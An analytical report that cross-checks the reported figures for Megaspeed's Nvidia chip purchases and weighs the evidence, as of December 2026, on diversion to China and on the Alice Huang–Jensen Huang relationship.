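Another total, almost $3 billion, comes from Megaspeed's filings in Singapore. Reuters reported it on 10 November 2026, in an explainer republished as AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and Liang gave more detail a day later. Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to nearly the same amount.

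A company's assets are everything it holds on a given date, which can include servers, cash, prepayments and money owed to it. The New York Times counted well under $2 billion of chips received by Megaspeed by the end of 2024. Unless the import records missed a large amount, some of the $3 billion was in assets other than chips.

Megaspeed's cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024, according to AsiaOne, although a company that pays cash for servers would normally record the cost there. Megaspeed may have bought its equipment on credit, or much of the $3 billion may not have been equipment at all. Its auditors gave it unqualified opinions, the best result available, but an audit of accounts does not involve tracing chips to their final users.

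Megaspeed's revenue is more informative about sales to China than its assets. The company took in $294 million in 2024 and lost $20 million after tax. Because it rents out computing power, $294 million is roughly the most that all its customers, Chinese or not, can have paid it for that service during the year. That is about a tenth of its assets. Hardware that serves Chinese customers can be worth many times what those customers pay in a year.

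### The $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's records

The Information published its $7.5 billion figure, which covers a whole network's chips, on the same day as the Reuters explainer. On 1 December Reuters reported on Megaspeed again, this time citing internal documents that recorded a much larger sum, about $13.3 billion in contracts, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The $16.7 billion in that title is the same sum in Singapore dollars. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries Reuters' list of the largest deals, converts it to S$17.2 billion, so a reader who misses the currency could mistake one sum for three different totals.

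The documents cover 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Reuters could not establish which of the approved deals the parties carried out, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US export licences that some deals may have needed. The documents do not show hardware reaching China. The $13.3 billion also includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not a total of completed sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*).

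The itemised deals add up to about $10.5 billion, of which only about $2.6 billion is for servers and components. That $2.6 billion is the part that most resembles Bloomberg's $4.6 billion of imports. About $5.6 billion consists of deposits and computing agreements with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Another $1.9 billion is for data-centre space, including a seven-year agreement worth $897 million with YTL DC South in Malaysia. Agreements between Megaspeed's own companies account for more than $300 million.

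Some entries almost certainly cover the same machines. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 "computing modules". Megaspeed most likely bought the servers and then rented them to Alibaba's subsidiary. If so, one set of machines adds $992 million to the total.

The same thing seems to have happened with a newer model. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, for $804 million. Among the Apex deals, Reuters lists a separate $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). That is exactly 180 petaflops per module, about the capacity of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training AI models. Megaspeed probably meant to buy these 249 racks and rent them out, though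 the match could be a coincidence.

Megaspeed may never have received them. Nvidia had put the company on its no-sales list in June 2025, according to EconoTimes, a month before the order. Aivres could still have had stock to sell, but an approved contract should not count as a delivery.

Deposits inflate the total in another way. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. AsiaOne calls the second one an order, but both work out at about $3.45 million a system, which suggests the same kind of payment. Each GB300 module cost Megaspeed about $3.23 million, so a deposit of that size would cover a whole rack. The New York Times could not find out in 2025 where Megaspeed got its billions, but Alibaba's subsidiary now seems to have supplied a large part of the money, at least for the Blackwells.

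The deposits and the imports may well be two stages of the same deals, with Apex paying first and Megaspeed then buying the chips. The timing and the number of chips fit this too. Megaspeed's rush of purchases before 15 May 2025 came just after the deposits. If each of the 1,055 systems was a rack of 72 chips, they held about 76,000 Blackwells, and by Bloomberg's count Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000. Reuters also reported that Apex made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies. The two deposits total $3.64 billion, so they could make up most of that sum.

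The H100 and H200 orders overlap with the earliest reported total. Reuters lists about $1.6 billion of these orders under Aivres, and the New York Times had found import records for nearly $2 billion of goods, mostly from Aivres, going to the same Malaysian subsidiary. The import records make it likely that Aivres delivered many of those servers, but they do not add to the amount Megaspeed bought.

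### The price of a chip

The Information's figures imply an average price of $31,250 a chip, and the Reuters list allows a rough check of that price. Speedmatrix's largest H100 order was $578 million for 2,362 servers, or about $245,000 a server. At eight chips a server, that is about $30,600 a chip.

Reuters does not give the number of chips in a server, so eight per server is an assumption. Eight is common in H100 servers, and four would make the price more than $61,000 a chip, far higher than other prices. Gardizy's *GPUs' Latest Magic Act*, for example, put the price of Nvidia's AI chips at $32,000.

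| Purchase or total | Sum | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information's network total | $7.5 billion | 240,000 | $31,250 |
| Speedmatrix, 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,896 (assuming eight a server) | about $30,600 |
| Speedmatrix, 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,704 (assuming eight a server) | about $30,400 |
| Speedmatrix, 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 17,984 (assuming eight a server) | about $30,400 |
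| Bloomberg's count of Megaspeed's imports | $4.6 billion | 136,000 | about $33,800 |
| Chinese universities and research institutes, from C4ADS | $1.7 million | 56 | about $30,400 |

Bloomberg's average is somewhat higher, probably because so many of its chips were Blackwells. Assuming 72 chips a module, the GB300 order works out at about $45,000 a chip. The C4ADS prices come from Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. Restricted chips cost no more inside China than in Malaysia, which is a little surprising, but this may not mean much because the records cover only 56 chips, all of them part of larger contracts.

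The $7.5 billion is therefore a reasonable value for 240,000 chips, but this does not confirm the number of chips. A report of 24,000 chips worth $750 million would imply the same price per chip. The price would also look right if The Information had simply multiplied its count by a typical price. There is no evidence that it did, but Gardizy's article also appeared in The Information, and 240,000 chips at $32,000 each would be worth about $7.7 billion, which is consistent with "at least $7.5 billion".

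### Whether the $7.5 billion includes Megaspeed's chips

Tom's Hardware described the network as a "labyrinth" of companies centred on Century Litong and connected to Megaspeed. Megaspeed could be part of the network or only do business with it, so it is unclear from this description whether the $7.5 billion includes Megaspeed's purchases.

More than half of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, which leaves fewer than 68,000 of other kinds. The Information reported 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, so more than 120,000 were of those two types. If both counts are right, the network got at least 52,000 H100s and H200s from somewhere other than Megaspeed's recorded imports, and the $7.5 billion cannot consist only of Megaspeed's purchases.

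The $7.5 billion could arithmetically include all of them. The rest of the network would then have obtained 104,000 chips for $2.9 billion, or about $27,900 each, which is a little low but possible if some were older A100s. However, more than a quarter of the 240,000 chips would have to be Blackwells, and the retellings that list the models mention only the A100, H100 and H200.

The $7.5 billion also probably includes at least some of Megaspeed's chips, because The Information reports that Speedmatrix won Alibaba as a customer. The best guess is that the two totals partly overlap. If the network's total includes Megaspeed's H100s and H200s but not its Blackwells, the overlap is at most about $2.1 billion, and the combined total, counting shared chips once, is at least $10 billion. The combined total could range from $7.5 billion, if every Megaspeed chip is already included, to $12.1 billion,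 if none is.

Techgear's article reported both $7.5 billion and $4.8 billion but gave readers no way to know whether to add them. Adding the later sum from Reuters would be a worse mistake. If Aivres delivered one of the 2,248 H200 servers to Speedmatrix in late 2024, for example, that server could appear in the New York Times' import records, Bloomberg's customs data and The Information's network total, and twice in the Reuters documents, as a purchase and as a rental to Apex. The four totals add up to $27.4 billion, which could include that server five times.

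Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes the result, others could check Bloomberg's figure of 136,000 against it. The census would be less useful for checking the figure of 240,000, because Megaspeed may never have owned many of those GPUs.

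Two much smaller sums concern equipment in China. Firms linked to Alice Huang had listed $270 million of AI servers there, not necessarily with banned chips, as security for financing. Separately, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than a five-hundredth of $7.5 billion, and C4ADS does not attribute them to Megaspeed. It considers its findings almost certainly too low because it could count only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to leave them out.

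| Sum | Reported by | Companies and years | What it counts | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | The New York Times, October 2025 | Megaspeed, through Speedmatrix; about a year from mid-2024 | Purchases | Malaysian import records |
| At least $4.6 billion (136,000 chips) | Bloomberg, December 2025 | Megaspeed; 2023 to November 2025 | Imports | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
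| About $13.4 million | C4ADS, September 2026 | Various shippers; 2023 to 2025 | Shipments diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China | Trade data |
| More than $4.8 billion | The New York Times, as cited by the Associated Press on 9 November 2026 | Megaspeed; two years | Purchases | Unclear |
| Almost $3 billion | Reuters, 10 November 2026; Liang, 11 November | Megaspeed; 2024 | Total assets, with liabilities nearly as large | Singapore company filings |
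| At least $7.5 billion (about 240,000 chips) | The Information, 10 November 2026 | Alice Huang's network; about three years | Value of chips supplied to Chinese companies, directly or by rental | Unclear |
| $270 million | Reuters, after 10 November 2026 | Firms linked to Alice Huang | AI servers in China listed as security for financing | Chinese central-bank records |
| About $4.2 billion | Reuters, before 1 December 2026 | Apex, paying Megaspeed and other companies | Advance payments for computing capacity | Unclear |
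| About $13.3 billion | Reuters, 1 December 2026 | Megaspeed; 2024 and 2025 | 110 approvals for orders, deposits, amendments, loans, leases and overlapping deals | Megaspeed's internal documents |

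## Evidence since mid-November on whether the chips reached China and what part the relationship played

Techgear's claim is true only if the chips went to China and the relationship between the two Huangs led to the sales. By 8 December 2026 there was far more evidence about where the chips went than about the relationship's role. US prosecutors had alleged that servers bought for Megaspeed and its customers went to China. The evidence about the relationship's role mostly concerned salespeople, some of whom did not work for Nvidia. The Justice Department had said it had no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

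### The US criminal case

On 8 December federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a superseding indictment, a new version of charges they first brought in March. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies, as a defendant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao conspired with Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and Chang managed its Taiwan office. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

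The Associated Press called the indictment the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling, in an article Broadband Breakfast republished as *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). It appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to such allegations, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

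Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes the alleged method. Around late February 2025, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, told Liaw that Super Micro's compliance checks kept Megaspeed from being a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia-equipped servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated the shipments to China and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. One of the customers was allegedly a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

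Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate US export controls. His plea makes the case stronger than untested accusations would, but Inquisitr does not specify which transactions he admitted, and he entered the plea before prosecutors made their Megaspeed allegations public.

If the allegations are true, at least some of Megaspeed's business involved physical shipments into China. Before the indictment, it was still possible that Megaspeed had kept all its chips in Southeast Asia and only rented them to Chinese companies, which the export rules generally allowed at the time.

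The most commonly reported figure for the case is $2.5 billion. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, gives it as the value of the servers in the scheme that Shao allegedly joined. According to Inquisitr, the figure comes from the March charges, in which prosecutors accused Liaw and Chang of scheming to divert Super Micro servers worth more than about $2.5 billion. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that the equipment was worth "billions of dollars", months before prosecutors publicly connected the case with Megaspeed. The $2.5 billion is therefore the total for the whole scheme, which also had other customers, so Megaspeed's share could be much smaller.

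The U.S. Department of Justice published two versions of its announcement with slightly different subtitles. In the national version, the defendants "Unlawfully Diverted" significant quantities of technology to China, while in the version from its New York prosecutors, they "Conspired to Unlawfully Divert" it. The second is closer to the charges, which are three counts of conspiracy against each defendant, with a combined maximum penalty of 30 years in prison (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Prosecutors can prove a conspiracy without showing that every server arrived, so even convictions might not establish how many chips reached China.

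The indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. Inquisitr, citing the Associated Press, reports that the indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to match her description. She owned Megaspeed until November 2023, so the label doesn't necessarily mean prosecutors think she still owned it in 2025.

The texts in the indictment may help clarify her disputed later role. In April 2025 Liaw asked Shao for a picture of the "boss", and Shao sent a group photo that included Megaspeed's former chief executive and chairperson. If that was Alice Huang, a businessman close to the company still regarded her as its boss about 17 months after she gave up her directorship. That would be consistent with Megaspeed's own account that she left in August 2025.

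### Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre

Bloomberg reported on 28 November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, and Free Malaysia Today republished the report as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The report is the most specific public evidence that restricted Nvidia chips reached a site connected with her, but the $7.5 billion claim is about A100s, H100s and H200s, not Blackwells.

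Chinese financing records appear to be important evidence. One lists a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*. Another lists a GB200 server, also a Blackwell product, at the same facility and identifies the Taiwanese company Gigabyte Technology as the rack's manufacturer.

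These records are more useful than those behind Reuters' earlier figure of $270 million in AI servers, which did not show whether the servers held banned chips. A GB300 is more powerful than an H200, so even the relaxed policy of January 2026 did not cover it. An unlicensed GB300 in Shanghai would have been there illegally, regardless of who brought it.

A loan record is still weaker evidence than an inspection, because borrowers sometimes exaggerate what they own and lenders do not always check. The loan is also oddly large. Megaspeed's own records list the price of a GB300 module as about $3.23 million, so one rack would normally secure far less than $14 million. The lender may have taken other security, or the rack may have been worth much more in China, where it would be hard to buy another.

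Gigabyte replied that it had shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence. That may clear Gigabyte if it did not know about any later movement, but it doesn't explain why Chinese records list a rack in Shanghai. If Gigabyte's account and the records are both right and concern the same equipment, somebody diverted it from its licensed destination to China. The records could also be wrong about where the rack was, or describe a different rack.

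### Inquiries in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's inquiry bears more directly on the chips in Techgear's claim, because Speedmatrix ordered thousands of servers with H100s and H200s. On 13 November the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. It also said it had never cleared Speedmatrix or Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

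Customs officers can compare the imports with declared exports, but smugglers would probably have declared the servers as something else or not at all. Looking for the servers themselves would be a better test. If Speedmatrix imported 5,000 and inspectors found all of them, with matching serial numbers, there would be little reason to suspect re-export.

Power capacity provides a rougher check. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre operator that is now ending the contract. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 18 megawatts could run about 14,000 chips. Megaspeed's internal approvals include orders for 5,698 H100 and H200 servers. At eight chips per server, those would hold about 45,600 chips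 and need more than three times as much power.

The rest did not necessarily go to China, because Megaspeed also leased space from YTL DC South and may not have received everything it ordered. But adding up all its leases would give an upper limit on how many chips it could have run in Malaysia, and so on how much of The Information's total could be explained by remote access to chips there.

The earlier Singapore case that The Information described reportedly ended for lack of evidence. Oreskovic reports that Jensen Huang told senators he had learned that the Singapore authorities had detained Alice Huang. He was probably referring to the same episode. Detention is not a finding of guilt, and the Singapore government is currently investigating Megaspeed, not her.

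Singapore has also charged a Chinese executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Tom's Hardware calls the servers "smuggled" in its headline, but says only that they "may contain Nvidia accelerators" in the article's opening. It covers the charge together with the Megaspeed inquiry, but it is unclear whether the executive had any connection with Alice Huang's companies. If not, the case would show that people were trying to get servers through Singapore improperly, but it would not add to the evidence on the $7.5 billion.

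### The Entity List decision

The Commerce Department's decision of 23 November covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Megaspeed International, its owner Swiftdata, and Speedmatrix. EconoTimes reports that the licence requirement applies to all goods under US export rules and that the department will normally refuse applications. Century Litong, the company at the centre of The Information's account, is not covered because it is in Shanghai.

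EconoTimes gives the terms of the listing but not the department's reasons. To list a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The government doesn't have to prove a past violation, and a company usually learns of its listing only when it is announced. The listing suggests that officials took the suspicions seriously, but it does not establish that any particular chip went to China.

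The listing still had practical effects. On 24 November, the day after it, DayOne began contacting its lenders about ending Speedmatrix's lease. If Megaspeed has to leave its data centres, investigators will need to track where the servers go or lose the chance to count them.

### The quantities compared with 240,000 chips

Even if every allegation about these shipments is true, the equipment accounts for only part of The Information's total. The table assumes eight chips per server, except for the Shanghai rack. It values the equipment in the US case at about $243,000 per server, the price Speedmatrix agreed to pay for H200 servers.

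| Equipment | Chips reported | Approximate number | Compared with 240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 servers that Liaw allegedly tried to order for Megaspeed | Nvidia, model unclear | More than 8,000 | More than 3% |
| All servers in the US case, about $2.5 billion | B200 and H200 | About 82,000 | About 34% |
| 917 servers in the Singapore case | Possibly Nvidia | About 7,300 | About 3% |
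| GB300 rack in the Shanghai loan record | Blackwell | 72 | 0.03% |

*US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026), on the small technology site Paktechstan, is the source for the chip models in the US case, which are less certain than the sum. The B200 is another Blackwell chip. Servers with B200s cost more than those with H200s, so 82,000 is probably too high. Some of the chips would also be B200s, which the retellings of The Information's report do not mention.

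It is also unconfirmed that the 240,000 include the 82,000, which would be about a third of the total. The US case concerns Super Micro's servers, but most of the Megaspeed purchases that The New York Times found in import records came from another manufacturer, Aivres. Neither Inquisitr nor The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) mentions Century Litong in its account of the indictment. The Information may have included Shao's purchases in its total, or it may not have known about them.

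The figures make it more believable that smugglers could have moved chips on a very large scale. Prosecutors now allege that one group, with help from a manufacturer's co-founder, got billions of dollars' worth of restricted servers into China before it was caught. Until March, it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could do this undetected.

### Megaspeed's and Nvidia's replies on diversion

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with US inspections. The company announced a "comprehensive census" of GPUs on 12 November, three days before PBS News reported its internal investigation. The law firm Megaspeed has hired for the census will also check its compliance with export controls, CNA reports.

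An honest count could help Megaspeed a great deal, since the suspicion rests partly on chips that nobody has publicly located. But Megaspeed is paying for the count, and a total alone would not be enough. Outsiders would need serial numbers to know that the chips in the data centres are the ones Megaspeed imported, and sales records for any it lawfully passed on.

Customs data showed that Megaspeed had imported more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, while Nvidia's records listed about 86,000, according to EconoTimes' article on Gigabyte. At the average price in the customs data, the difference of about 50,000 GPUs would be worth about $1.7 billion.

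EconoTimes doesn't say whether Nvidia's figure of 86,000 counts chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, chips it traced through server makers or chips its staff saw. Nvidia sells many chips to server makers and may not always learn who buys the servers. Customs data can also count the same goods twice, for example when they move between Malaysia and Indonesia. Diversion could also explain the difference, but the difference alone doesn't favour it over the other explanations.

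Nvidia has maintained that its checks found no indication of diversion, but the US indictment gives a reason not to rely too much on those checks. Liaw, Chang and their associates allegedly set up "dummy" servers, non-working copies for inspectors to see after the real machines had left for China. The published accounts do not connect the dummies with Megaspeed's own data centres. Still, the alleged scheme shows how an inspector could count the expected number of machines and miss a diversion.

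### Whether ordinary sales channels could explain the supply

None of this evidence about China depends on the personal relationship. Techgear also claims that the relationship led to the sales, but two of The Information's November reports suggest that Alice Huang obtained chips the same way other large customers did.

Nvidia's sales team reportedly introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before the export controls of 2022. The team had a commercial reason to do so, because Alibaba wanted computing power and a partner outside China could provide it if the United States restricted direct sales. The Information calls the arrangement a "workaround" in its headline, but an introduction made before the controls existed could not itself have broken them. The sales staff may have expected restrictions, or the business may have become a workaround only later.

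The other report concerned Alice Huang's access to Jay Puri, Nvidia's sales chief. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to the Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, and it is not unusual for a customer of that size to have access to the head of sales. It is harder to establish how Megaspeed became so large, and whether Alice Huang had this access before her companies were buying enough chips to justify it.

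Megaspeed's cash could explain much of the growth. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex appears to have paid it $3.64 billion in deposits in March 2025. Few sellers would need a personal reason to accept an order from a buyer with that much cash, although a careful seller would ask where the money came from.

The texts in the US indictment also show that Liaw was keen to sell. On about 1 April 2025 he thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July he told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and urged him to "quickly order 256 servers". If Shao was buying for Megaspeed, as prosecutors allege, Liaw was seeking its business a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. That supply channel seems to have depended on Liaw's wish to sell and his alleged willingness to deceive his own company, not on any favour from Jensen Huang.

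The ordinary explanation is weaker for 2023. Megaspeed won Nvidia's "stamp of approval" within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today, and Nvidia probably could not have properly examined a new company that quickly.

But Megaspeed had existed since 2015 under the name 7Road International, and Alice Huang reportedly already knew Nvidia's sales staff. "Creation" may refer to the March 2023 name change, in which case Nvidia could have done most of its checks earlier. The approval may also have come before Alice and Jensen Huang became close, since The Information dates their relationship only to "at least 2023".

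AI chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and a server maker such as Aivres had to get its chips from Nvidia, which could have favoured some buyers over others. Help from Nvidia's leadership would have made the most difference then. By 2025, Alice Huang's companies had billions in deposits and several suppliers, so they probably needed that help much less. Ordinary sales channels therefore explain the later purchases better than they explain the early approvals, and most of the purchases that outsiders have documented are later ones.

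### Nvidia's bar on sales to Megaspeed

Nvidia cut off Alice Huang's company, Megaspeed, while her relationship with Jensen Huang was still going on, which is the best evidence that the relationship's influence had limits. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sales list, EconoTimes reports. Jensen Huang testified that the relationship continued after that, according to Oreskovic.

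The timing weakens this argument somewhat. Once federal investigators had asked for the records, continuing to sell would have been very risky for Nvidia, and even a chief executive who wanted to protect a customer might not have tried. Megaspeed had also made most of its recorded purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. The bar therefore shows that Alice Huang could not always get chips from Nvidia, but it is weak evidence of whether she had special help before the investigators arrived.

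According to Fortune's headline on the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang said the reason for the bar was that Megaspeed would not open some boxes. That fits The Information's report that a US official had found equipment still in its packaging, but it is harder to reconcile with Megaspeed's claim that it cooperated with inspections. Huang's and Megaspeed's accounts could both be true if Megaspeed allowed inspections by the US government but refused Nvidia's staff. Commerce officials and Singapore's police carried out a joint check at the company in June 2025, the same month as the bar, and their findings would help settle this.

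### The Senate testimony and the board's inquiry

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reports that he defended Nvidia's compliance with export controls. PBS News reported that he also told the senators he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He testified that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of whether it had.

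Five days later prosecutors unsealed their allegations about Megaspeed. His testimony could still have been true, because the prosecutors had texts between Liaw and Shao that Nvidia may never have seen. For the same reason, a lack of evidence at Nvidia could prove little.

He also argued that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". The alleged scheme partly supports him. Nvidia supplied Super Micro, which was to sell servers to a Japanese company ordering for Shao, who was allegedly buying for Megaspeed. Nvidia could easily have lost track of them. But Megaspeed was also a very large customer and one of Nvidia's cloud partners, and Nvidia's staff had visited its data centres, so Nvidia was much closer to the chips there.

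The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part. Newsweek reported that a department official had said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by either. According to Inquisitr, Attorney General Todd Blanche said in television interviews on 6 December that the department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Blanche spoke two days before the unsealing, so he presumably knew what prosecutors had found about Megaspeed.

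These statements are good evidence against the most serious reading of Techgear's claim, that Jensen Huang knowingly helped to send restricted chips to China. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the relationship led to sales. A chief executive who moved a friend's lawful order up the queue might break his company's conflict-of-interest rules without committing a crime, and prosecutors might have no reason to mention it.

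The board's outside inquiry, led by Joon Kim, is better placed to find out whether the relationship affected sales. Nvidia has described its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial activity. The inquiry could check that description against company records of who approved the partnership in 2023 and how Nvidia allocated scarce chips. The board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, after President Trump intervened, but EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the board was still reviewing related issues. His return therefore does not mean the board has found that the relationship had no effect on sales.
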